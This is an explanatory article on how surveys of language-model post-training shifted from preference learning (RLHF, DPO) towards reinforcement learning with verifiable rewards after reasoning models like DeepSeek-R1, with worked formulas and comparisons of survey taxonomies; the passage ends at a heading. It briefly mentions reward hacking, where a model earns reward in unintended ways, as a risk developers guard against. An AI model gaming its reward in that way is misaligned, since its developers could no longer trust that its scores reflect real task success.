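# How surveys of language-model post-training were reorganized after reasoning models

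## Preference learning, verifiable rewards and the arrival of reasoning models

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus. Companies use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, turns down some requests and works through problems. Much of it relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Until 2024, surveys of post-training were mostly about preference learning, where the score comes from judgments of which of two or more answers is better, and their writers called the subject alignment. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) changed that. Both are reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They learn to do this largely through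 reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In reviews from 2025 and 2026, preference learning is one part of a larger subject, and training on checked answers often takes up more space.

Reviewers disagree about how to classify the newer training. Some treat it as a way to make models more capable, some as a way to align them, and some as the older method with a different reward. The disagreement depends partly on how the methods work and partly on what people mean by alignment.

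### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A model that has only been pre-trained continues whatever text it gets and has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out what became the standard remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They started from OpenAI's GPT-3 and hired 40 contractors to provide the feedback.

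The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. The contractors answered prompts, some from users of OpenAI's service and some they wrote themselves, and the team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these prompts with their answers.

In the second step, the contractors ranked the models' competing answers to about 33,000 prompts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) noted in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The OpenAI team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

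The usual way to fit a reward model uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance that people prefer A. If the person did choose A, the training error is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chose B, the error is 1.31, and the fitting procedure moves the scores in the other direction. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt would change nothing, so a reward model's number carries information only beside its numbers for other answers to the same prompt.

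The third step needs no new human labels. The language model writes answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the scores to adjust the language model. PPO limits the size of each update and trains a value model, which predicts from a partial answer how much reward the finished answer will earn. The advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted reward. PPO makes a choice of words more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

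With no further constraint, this loop would push the model towards any text that the reward model happens to overrate. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty, and maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The log term, averaged over the model's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. β sets the size of the penalty for this difference. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as probable as it was in the starting model loses 0.1 × log 20, or 0.30, from its score.

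Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and the penalty keeps the language model's answers similar to them. The penalty also preserves variety, because a model trained without it can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Ouyang and colleagues named their models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the largest model's answers over GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and they preferred even the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version over those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where answers should use only the text in the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Scores fell on some other tasks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The team called this drop an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing some pre-training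 back in. They wrote that the models had learned mostly the preferences of their contractors and researchers, which they distinguished from human values in general.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result. For any reward function, the model that best satisfies the KL-penalized objective has the starting model's probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to one. Solving for r gives the reward of an answer as β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between two answers. This leaves an ordinary classification problem over preference pairs, which a developer can solve by adjusting the language model directly. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers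 that of the rejected one, and the step is larger where the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO and DPO on the same prompts. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one and scored slightly higher on average.

### Verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the loop of answering, scoring and updating, but takes the score from a verifier, a program or rule that checks the answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a maths example and a coding example. In the maths example, the model must find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It writes out its working and puts its final answer in a box, and a short routine extracts the number and compares it with the correct answer, 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, regardless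 of the working. In the coding example, the model must write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The verifier is a set of unit tests that run the function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and compare the outputs with 0, 1 and 55. The reward is 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise, although some developers give partial credit.

A prompt like "explain opportunity cost" has no such check. A good answer is clear, complete and helpful, and readers may disagree on all three. For this reason, one researcher quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* considered human preferences an imperfect fit for reward-based training.

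The name RLVR comes from Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert recalls that the team first planned to call the method RLGT, for "ground truth". That name fits poorly because many checkable tasks have no single right answer. For example, many different programs can pass the same tests.

Lambert and colleagues kept the RLHF objective, including its KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a verifier. A correct answer received a reward of 10 and an incorrect one 0. They applied this as the last stage of training, after SFT and DPO, on just under 30,000 prompts. Half were maths problems and half were instructions with a constraint that a program can test. In the largest version of the model, with 405 billion parameters, the RLVR stage raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 59.9 to 67.3, and the score on a test of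 precise instruction-following from 85.0 to 86.0. One coding score fell from 97.2 to 95.9.

Preference data still played a part in training with verifiable rewards. PPO needs a value model, and the team got its best results by initializing it from a general reward model. But adding the reward model's scores to the verifier's gave noisier results than using the verifier alone. With a weaker KL penalty, the model moved further from its starting point and its average score across all evaluations generally fell. A verifier that checks only school mathematics doesn't detect losses in other abilities.

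Models were trained on the correctness of their answers before the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) was in use. STaR, the "self-taught reasoner" of 2022, had a model write out its reasoning and then trained it on the reasoning that led to right answers. Lambert also lists TRICE, which used known answers to improve written reasoning, and VinePPO, which used a PPO-based algorithm with right-or-wrong rewards on maths questions. Lambert and colleagues described RLVR as a simplified form of the STaR line of work. They claimed to broaden it by including several kinds of checkable task in a recipe for a general-purpose model. In Lambert's account, most of the earlier methods either did not scale as far as DeepSeek-R1's or improved mathematics and coding but reduced overall performance.

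### Group relative policy optimization

PPO's value model is usually about as large as the model in training, which makes it expensive. It also has a hard job when the only reward arrives at the end of a long answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, removed it. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024) its researchers introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers, each answer i gets a reward rᵢ, and its advantage is

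Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if the advantage is negative. When the reward depends only on the finished answer, every token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer gets the same advantage.

Suppose the model answers a maths question eight times and a verifier finds two answers correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The size of the push depends on how the rest of the group did:

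| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The advantage is large in magnitude for a lone success on a hard question or a lone failure on an easy one. The scale of the reward doesn't affect the advantage, because the mean and standard deviation scale with it. If a correct answer earned 10 points instead of 1, both would be ten times larger.

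If all eight answers are correct, they give no training signal. Every reward equals the mean, so the numerator and denominator of the advantage formula are both zero. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the standard deviation, which avoids division by zero but leaves every advantage at zero. The same happens if all eight answers are wrong. GRPO can therefore learn only from groups that contain both correct and wrong answers, and the training method in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards all others.

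The formula also works with scores from a preference reward model. If a reward model gives four answers the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.5, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 1.27, and the advantages are +1.18, +0.39, 0 and −1.57. Subtracting the group's mean suits these scores because they are meaningful only relative to one another. *DeepSeekMath* makes a similar point. DeepSeek first used GRPO with a trained reward model, which scored 64 answers to each question. However, that model had learned from checks on whether answers were correct, so its scores were indirectly based on a rule.

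GRPO is attractive mainly because it needs fewer computing resources than PPO. DeepSeek compared the two on a mathematics task in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting but came close to GRPO after DeepSeek tuned one parameter.

The KL penalty constrains the model less in this kind of training. DeepSeek periodically reset the reference model to the latest version of the model in training, so the model could move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* drop the penalty altogether to encourage exploration. A verifier that checks whether an answer is 77 stays accurate however far the model drifts, which removes one of the reasons RLHF uses the penalty. The loss of variety remains a concern,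 as does the decline in other abilities that the Tülu 3 team saw.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The surveys of 2025 and 2026 respond to a result that DeepSeek published in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO, without any example answers, to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pre-trained. A rule checked the final answer to each maths problem, and a compiler ran code against test cases. The model earned a further reward for placing its reasoning between set markers. The team used no neural reward model, citing the resources needed to retrain one and the risk of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

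During training, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to recheck earlier steps and try other approaches, although no post-training example had demonstrated this. The pre-training data may have included such examples, since the base model had been trained on a large amount of text containing worked reasoning, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model, came from a longer recipe whose final stage used preference reward models for general prompts, so the best-known model trained with verifiable rewards also relied on preference learning.

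The headline figure is accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* reports a rise from 15.6% at the start of training to 71.0% at the end. The later version of the paper reports a final accuracy of 77.9%, a gain of 62.3 percentage points. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain about half as large, from 39.2% to 71.0%, or 31.8 points.

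Most of the difference comes from the starting point. The 15.6% belongs to DeepSeek-V3-Base, and the 39.2% belongs to DeepSeek-V3, which is the same base model after SFT and reinforcement learning that R1-Zero never went through. The climb from 15.6% therefore measures what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards did to one model, including whatever the base model had to learn about answering questions at all. The comparison with 39.2% measures how much better R1-Zero did than a model given DeepSeek's existing post-training instead. The table in Liu and colleagues' survey mixes the two kinds of comparison. Its row for Magistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral, is a true before-and-after measurement, from 32.2% to 65.8%.

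Other developers followed quickly. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports from 2025 on reasoning models, beginning with DeepSeek-R1. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called DeepSeek-R1 "quite influential" on that year's work in reinforcement learning for language models.

### Alignment and capability

Writers on post-training use "alignment" in a narrow and a broad sense. Narrow alignment means making a model's values and conduct acceptable, so that it does not deceive people or help them commit crimes. Broad alignment means making a model do whatever its developers or users intend, including behaving well where they want it to, keeping to a requested format and getting a sum right. A method intended to let a model solve tasks it would otherwise fail is a capability technique, even if it also changes the model's conduct.

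The InstructGPT paper uses "alignment" in both senses. Ouyang and colleagues aimed to train models to act in accordance with the user's intention, which is the broad sense. They then spelled this out as being helpful, honest and harmless, and honesty and harmlessness belong to the narrow sense. The two senses conflict when a user wants help with something harmful.

Later surveys differ in how they separate alignment from reasoning. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, introduce RLHF as a way to address unhelpful, dishonest or unsafe outputs, and RLVR as a way to develop reasoning. Lambert similarly distinguishes methods that "align preferences" from training on verifiable tasks to increase capabilities. Liu and colleagues describe aligning models with human preferences, values and "specific task requirements", and list reasoning as a separate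 goal. The task requirement for a maths problem is a correct answer, so their description of alignment covers most of RLVR, even though they treat the two in separate chapters.

Rafailov and colleagues draw the distinction differently, describing preference learning as selecting the desired behaviour from a model's wide knowledge and abilities. In their example, a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should write code like the best programmers in its training data. The model already has the ability, and training determines when it uses it. The same distinction applies to a model that starts getting AIME problems right after RLVR. The training added capability if the model could not have found the solutions before, but if it could have found them and seldom did, the training made it do reliably what its users wanted, which is alignment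 in the broad sense. Average accuracy would rise in either case, so the rise alone does not show which occurred.

Some verifiable rewards do not involve hard problems. Half of the RLVR prompts in Tülu 3 tested whether an answer obeyed an explicit constraint in the user's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues had counted following instructions among a user's explicit intentions and trained for it with human rankings, whereas Lambert and colleagues used a program that returned a reward of 10 or 0.

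## How survey contents changed between 2024 and 2026

A program can reward a model for following an instruction as easily as for getting a sum right, so writers of post-training surveys must decide where to place reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Few defend their choice. Most put RLVR in a chapter and describe the methods, so readers must infer from the arrangement whether the writers regard it as alignment, capability training or a variant of RLHF.

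### Inferring a survey's position

A survey's title and stated purpose give the first indication of how it classifies methods. A survey of "alignment techniques" that includes RLVR implicitly treats RLVR as an alignment technique. A survey of "post-training" does not imply this, because the term does not refer to a purpose.

A survey's taxonomy, the set of categories it sorts methods into, is usually more informative. Some writers put RLVR beside DPO under "alignment", and others put it under "reasoning", depending on which methods they think it resembles. This placement is informative only when the categories are based on purpose. Categories based on algorithm reveal little about how writers see RLVR, since PPO and GRPO can both use either verifiable or preference-based rewards.

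The results that writers cite for RLVR may be task scores, such as accuracy on contest mathematics or the share of programs that pass their tests. They may also be measures of conduct, such as how often a model makes things up or helps with a crime. The before-and-after AIME figures that Liu and colleagues collected are task scores. Writers who called RLVR an alignment technique in the narrow sense but cited only task scores would have given no evidence for the label. A few results are hard to classify, such as those from Tülu 3's instruction-following test, which produces a score but measures whether a model did as the user asked.

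These three tests can give different results for the same work. They show only what the writers assumed, not whether a classification is right.

### One survey in two versions

Wang and colleagues' survey is the clearest case of the change because its two versions are very different. The first appeared on 23 July 2024 as *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques: RLHF, RLAIF, PPO, DPO and More*. (RLAIF is RLHF with a language model in place of the human judges.) The team started from the problem that training data of mixed quality can lead a model to give undesired responses, and presented the methods as ways to bring models into line with human expectations.

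All 13 categories of methods concern preference optimization. Some cover whether people or models supply the judgments, and whether those judgments are pairwise comparisons, ranked lists or good-or-bad marks on single answers. Others cover training. Several methods correct for the tendency of preference-trained models to write longer answers, some collect fresh judgments as the model changes, and some merge preference learning with SFT.

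Much of this detail is there because a survey writer in mid-2024 had dozens of preference methods to put in order. In the introduction to his textbook, Lambert recalls that DPO appeared in May 2023 but produced no clearly influential model for several months. Then developers found that it needed a lower learning rate (the setting for the size of each training step) and used it successfully in models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. Researchers spent 2024 publishing what he calls "never-ending variants on the algorithm". Money was also a factor, because human preference data cost $100,000 to $1 million, which groups outside the large companies could not afford.

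When the survey appeared, researchers were already training models on checked answers, as in STaR, and DeepSeek had introduced GRPO five months earlier, though the name RLVR did not appear until November. The team's definition of the subject, which was ordinary at the time, left such work outside the survey's 13 categories.

The survey is now called *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training: A Survey*. The new title drops "alignment", and reinforcement learning, previously one group of techniques among several, is now the subject. The preprint's revised versions are time-stamped 8 April, 30 April and 16 May 2026. These are probably submission dates, since the first version's time stamp matches, to the second, the submission time given in a listing of Wang and colleagues' survey. If so, the team did not revise the 2024 text for more than 20 months, then revised it three times in under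 six weeks.

RLVR had no category in the survey in 2024. In the May 2026 version, it fills about 35 pages, or about two thirds of the space given to RLVR, RLHF and DPO. On-policy RLHF and iterative DPO together fill about 6 pages. On-policy training uses answers the model has just written, and iterative DPO approximates this by collecting new preference pairs from the latest model between rounds. Offline DPO, which uses a fixed set of pairs gathered in advance, fills about 12 pages.

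The statement of the problem has also changed, though less neatly. In one abstract of the revised survey, Wang and colleagues write that models "can still produce harmful or misaligned outputs" after pre-training and SFT, and list RLHF and RLVR among the methods researchers have proposed to address this. Taken literally, that makes RLVR a remedy for harmful outputs. Another abstract of the same survey adds that models struggle in domains like mathematics and coding, which gives RLVR a separate purpose. The body of the survey supports the second reading by introducing RLVR as a way to develop reasoning. The first abstract's wording is probably loose drafting and does not show that the team believes RLVR makes models harmless.

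The abstract that mentions mathematics and coding also gives DPO as an example of RLHF, and PPO and GRPO as examples of RLVR. This would have puzzled a reader in 2022, because OpenAI had used PPO for RLHF in InstructGPT. DPO also doesn't use reinforcement learning. But by 2026, developers used PPO and GRPO so heavily with verifiable rewards that the algorithms' names could stand for the reward. The other abstract more carefully describes both RLHF and RLVR as building on PPO, GRPO, DPO and other methods. The revised survey likewise fits all of them into one mathematical framework.

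### The order of chapters in Lambert's textbook

Lambert has published his textbook online while writing it, with a log of changes that begins in May 2024. He drafted chapters on rejection sampling, reward models and preferences that year, and added material on policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, in January 2025. A section on reasoning first appears in the log in April 2025, three months after the release of DeepSeek-R1. The June entry records many improvements to the coverage of RLVR and reasoning.

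In the 17 January 2026 edition, reasoning was still chapter 14, in a group called "Advanced", and direct alignment, Lambert's name for DPO and its relatives, was chapter 12. In the 7 February edition, reasoning is chapter 7 and direct alignment is chapter 8. The log lists a major reorganization of the chapters in January, so Lambert moved the reasoning chapter in the second half of that month. Reasoning is now in the "Core Training Pipeline" group, with instruction tuning, reward models and reinforcement learning.

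According to the log, Lambert reorganized the online version to match the print edition from Manning, a technical publisher, rather than because he judged that reasoning had become more important than DPO. The new order also suits teaching. The reasoning chapter comes straight after the chapter on PPO and GRPO, the algorithms that reasoning models use, and Lambert's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* likewise follows two lectures on those algorithms. Still, Lambert probably didn't regard reasoning as a specialist topic, since he took it out of the advanced group and writes in the February edition that RLVR and reasoning training are among the main areas of innovation in post-training.

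The book also classifies RLVR inconsistently, which suggests that the classification matters little to Lambert. The introduction to the February edition divides post-training into three kinds. SFT teaches a model the format of questions and answers. Preference fine-tuning aligns it to human preferences, mostly in style, with a smaller gain in capabilities. RLVR "boosts performance on verifiable domains". One chapter later, Lambert describes preference fine-tuning as a growing field that includes learning from code execution and mathematics, along with other methods inspired by o1, which makes RLVR part of preference learning. His outline of the book describes the core pipeline, including the reasoning chapter, as a set of techniques for aligning models to human preferences. He does not argue for any of these placements or try to reconcile them, and his explanations of the methods don't depend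 on which one a reader adopts.

The abstract has changed in the same direction as the chapters. In February 2026, Lambert described the book there as a gentle introduction to the core methods of RLHF. By November, he described it as a comprehensive introduction to post-training, "organized around the canonical RLHF recipe", and wrote that the field had grown from RLHF into a broader set of techniques. He is considering a second edition in a few years that would present it as a post-training book. Neither abstract mentions RLVR or reasoning models, so someone who read only the abstracts would not know about the chapter that moved.

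### New surveys in 2025

Authors who started a new survey after DeepSeek-R1's release could adopt a new arrangement much sooner than those revising an existing one. *LLM Post-Training: A Deep Dive into Reasoning Large Language Models* (Kumar et al., 2025) was posted on 28 February 2025, less than six weeks after the model's release. It has three main branches: fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and test-time scaling. Test-time scaling means spending more computation when a model answers, for example by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts.

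This taxonomy sorts methods by technique. RLHF and RLVR belong to the same branch because human preferences and automatic checks are both sources of reward, which leaves open whether RLVR is a form of alignment. The word "alignment" is much less prominent than in the 2024 version of Wang and colleagues' survey. Kumar and colleagues list model alignment as one emerging direction, alongside scalable adaptation and inference-time reasoning.

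*A Survey on Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Tie et al., 2025), which appeared about a week later, divides the field differently, into five paradigms: fine-tuning, alignment, reasoning, efficiency, and integration and adaptation. It places RLHF under alignment and reinforcement learning for reasoning under a separate paradigm. This comes much closer to grouping methods by their purpose.

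The five paradigms, however, are different kinds of category. Fine-tuning is a technique, alignment and reasoning are aims, and efficiency is a constraint on how a developer pursues any aim, so a single training run can fit several at once. For example, Tülu 3's training rewards the model for obeying constraints such as a word limit. This is clearly reinforcement learning in Kumar and colleagues' scheme. In Tie and colleagues' scheme, it could count as alignment, because it makes the model do what its user asked, or as reasoning, because developers use the same training method for mathematics. DPO is similarly hard to classify when the preferred answer in each pair is a correct solution and the rejected one is wrong. Separating alignment from reasoning works well for the typical cases of 2025, a chatbot that learns from human ratings and a model that learns from maths problems, but less well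 for anything between them.

In July 2024, Wang and colleagues used "alignment" to name the subject of a survey they called comprehensive. By September 2025, some survey writers were treating a focus on alignment as a shortcoming. In a table comparing their survey with earlier ones, Liu and colleagues label some of them "Alignment only". They aimed to cover reinforcement learning throughout a model's development and use, and by that standard a survey of preference learning covers only part of the subject. They describe RLVR as a key innovation behind recent advances in reasoning, and treat it separately from alignment.

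Writers include tables of this kind to show that a new survey is needed, and they choose the columns, so the tables need some caution. Wang and colleagues likewise claimed in 2024 that the literature lacked a comprehensive survey categorizing alignment methods, and in the 2026 version of their survey that it lacked a detailed technical comparison of post-training methods. The "Alignment only" label is good evidence of what Liu and colleagues expected their readers to want from a survey in 2025, but weaker evidence about the earlier surveys, some of which may have left out training on checked answers because they were meant to cover something else.

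Revision dates are also a poor guide to when the subject changed. Kumar et al. and Tie et al. had reorganized it by March 2025, but Lambert did not move his reasoning chapter until January 2026, and Wang et al. did not revise their survey until April 2026. A reader who relied only on the two later revisions would date the change about a year too late.

### Surveys that still center on preferences

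Surveys still cover preference learning. *ACM Computing Surveys*, a leading journal for reviews in computer science, published one on human preference learning for language models in 2026. The survey's scope may have been settled a year or more before publication, but the editors still considered the subject worth a full-length review when most new reasoning models relied on RLVR.

Lambert's book is stronger evidence because he was revising it until shortly before publication and knew the newer methods firsthand from working on the project that named RLVR. Manning published it in July 2026 as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with the subtitle "Alignment and post-training of LLMs". In the February edition, Lambert explains that he concentrates on preference learning because RLHF is more established than RLVR, whose methods were changing much faster, and he wanted to record RLHF's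 first stable literature. He also thinks that RLHF raises the lasting question of how to put complex human values and objectives into systems that people use every day, a question that a verifier for arithmetic does not help answer.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the subtitle "From First Principles to Reasoning Models", yet it keeps a full chapter on RLHF. The chapter covers preference data, Bradley–Terry reward models, PPO with a KL penalty, and reward hacking, followed by DPO and three related methods. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, ORPO combines preference learning with SFT, and SimPO needs no reference model. This textbook keeps RLHF and the direct methods together because both learn from preferences, whereas Lambert puts reasoning between reinforcement learning and direct preference methods.

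The chapter opens by describing RLHF as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference. Hand-written reward functions were the norm in reinforcement learning for games and robots, where a programmer could specify what counted as success. Verifiers bring that approach back for tasks in which success is easy to specify. In the history of reinforcement learning, RLVR is therefore the more traditional method, although surveys of language models present RLHF first.

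The works compared here differ in both their subject and the way they divide it:

| Work | Date | Subject in the title | Place of preference learning | Place of RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, first version | July 2024 | Alignment techniques | All 13 categories | No category |
| Kumar and colleagues | February 2025 | Post-training and reasoning models | Reinforcement learning branch | Reinforcement learning branch |
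| Tie and colleagues | March 2025 | Post-training | Alignment | Reasoning |
| Liu and colleagues | September 2025 | Reinforcement learning across a model's life cycle | Alignment | Reasoning, treated separately |
| Lambert, earlier order | 17 January 2026 | RLHF | Several chapters, with direct methods in chapter 12 | Chapter 14, "Advanced" |
| Lambert, later order | 7 February 2026 | RLHF | Several chapters, with direct methods in chapter 8 | Chapter 7, "Core Training Pipeline" |
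| Wang and colleagues, revised version | May 2026 | Reinforcement learning for post-training | About 18 pages | About 35 pages |

### What page counts measure

Wang and colleagues' survey had no category for RLVR before they revised it, and the revision has about 35 pages on the topic. Because the same team wrote both versions, differences between authors cannot explain the change. The page counts show that the team's attention moved, but it is easy to read too much into them.

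Wang and colleagues devote nearly twice as many pages to RLVR as to preference methods. Lambert's February edition devotes 12 pages to reasoning and 45 to four chapters mainly about preferences (reward models, direct alignment, the nature of preferences and preference data), going by the page on which each chapter starts. Although the two editions are three months apart, they have different purposes, so their page counts do not establish how important each method is. A writer who wants a book to last has good reason to spend fewer pages on methods that may soon be out of date.

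Another 35 pages of Lambert's book cover reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, which developers use with both kinds of reward, so counting those pages towards either side would be arbitrary. The figures for Wang and colleagues' survey have the same problem, because a GRPO improvement tested on maths problems will usually appear under RLVR even if it would work just as well with a preference reward model. Part of the apparent growth of RLVR is general progress in reinforcement learning that researchers happened to make on tasks with checkable answers, where experiments need no human raters.

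Page counts also follow the number of publications. Wang and colleagues spend about twice as many pages on offline DPO as on on-policy RLHF and iterative DPO together. Offline DPO takes little compute and is easy to modify, and academic groups produced many versions of it. The page counts don't show that it contributed twice as much to the assistants people use. Lambert's teaching material gives different results depending on whether one counts lectures or compares chapter lengths. In his six-lecture course, reasoning has its own lecture, while instruction tuning, reward models and rejection sampling share another. In his book, the chapter on reward models is longer than the one on reasoning.

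The counts also don't show how much developers use each method. In his chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert writes that reasoning models still rely on large amounts of RLHF. He describes the change since o1 as mainly a reallocation among training stages, with far more RLVR and the other techniques in a different order. Developers often don't publish the details of that mixture, so surveys can't cover them. DeepSeek described its rule-based training in enough detail for others to copy it within weeks, which partly explains how much has been written about RLVR since then.

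## The view that preference learning is for alignment and verifiable rewards are for capability

Tie and colleagues' survey of March 2025 puts alignment and reasoning under separate headings, and two surveys from that September divide the methods in a similar way. On this view, developers use preference learning to make a model behave acceptably and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to make it better at hard problems. Neither of the September teams defends the division at length, but their surveys contain material for a good argument in its favor.

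### A survey written around reasoning

Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) make this division in the introduction to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They write that reinforcement learning first became prominent in language models as a strategy for "human alignment", and that RLHF and DPO markedly improved models' helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A newer trend, which came with o1 and DeepSeek-R1, aims "not merely to align behavior but to incentivize reasoning itself". They add that DeepSeek's training produced sophisticated reasoning in base models before any alignment stage. R1-Zero had no preference training of its own and could still solve contest problems, so a developer can do one kind of training without the other.

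The main text is 64 pages long. About 20 pages cover the components of training, which are reward design, the algorithms that update the model, and the choice of which questions and answers to learn from. Another 14 cover applications such as coding, robotics and medicine, and 9 cover datasets, training environments and software. A 7-page chapter on unsolved problems discusses whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or brings out existing ones, whether it generalizes better than SFT, how much depends on the starting model, which training tricks work, and whether to reward final answers or individual steps. These questions are all about how training improves performance, not what a model should value or whose judgment it should follow.

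The team's stated aim is to find ways to scale reinforcement learning towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. They start from game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself for a narrow, well-specified reward. A verifier gives a language model a similar reward in mathematics and programming. OpenAI reported that o1 improved smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason about each question, which gave developers another way to improve models besides enlarging pre-training. A model that generates its own training data also depends less on the limited supply of human text. Human preferences fit this plan badly because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, feedback from people is often slow, expensive and impractical on tasks that require superhuman expertise.

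The survey barely covers safety. No chapter or section heading mentions safety, honesty, alignment or human values. The word "safety" occurs once in the first 40 pages, in a suggestion that future training might combine automatic rewards with "minimal human oversight for safety and alignment". Those pages mention helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together twice, both times to describe what preference methods are for. The phrase "value alignment" also occurs twice, but in descriptions of datasets of maths problems and code repairs. The survey does not explain what values a model would learn from these datasets, and the phrase is probably loose wording.

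The omission partly reflects the survey's scope, since a survey of reasoning models need not cover refusals or honesty. It also suggests that the team considered conduct a separate subject, which other people study with other methods, but it is not evidence that RLVR leaves conduct unchanged.

Another survey from the same period, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by Zhang, Geng and colleagues, goes further in organizing reinforcement learning by ability. It covers the training of agents, which are models that take a series of actions in an environment. It sorts more than 500 works by six capabilities (planning, tool use, memory, reasoning, self-improvement and perception) and again by field of application. However, its main contrast is between training a model to produce a single response and training it to act over many steps. RLHF on chat answers and RLVR on maths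 problems fall in the first group, because in each case the model writes one answer and gets one score.

### Alignment and RLVR as separate branches

Liu and colleagues divide their subject into five branches: pre-training, alignment, RLVR, datasets and benchmarks, and open-source frameworks. They describe this as a life cycle, although only pre-training and alignment are stages of training, while RLVR is a method and the other two are resources. The alignment branch covers RLHF, DPO and related methods, and reward model design. The RLVR branch covers the algorithms that followed GRPO, along with work on images and video, agents, and models that adjust how long they reason.

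Liu and colleagues say their survey covers the older alignment methods only briefly because comprehensive surveys of them already exist. They emphasize RLVR because, in their account, research on reinforcement learning for language models gradually shifted towards it in 2025.

Despite the separate branches, the survey lists among its contributions a discussion of how verifiable rewards lead to "improved model performance and alignment". Its table of results supports the claim about performance, comparing models trained with reinforcement learning with baseline models on six benchmarks covering contest mathematics, graduate-level science, programming, general knowledge and repairs to real software. OpenAI's o1, for example, scores 79.2% on AIME, against 9.3% for GPT-4o. None of the six benchmarks measures honesty, harmlessness or what people prefer. The remark about alignment makes more sense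 if the word is used broadly, but that usage undermines the division between the branches.

### The case for the division

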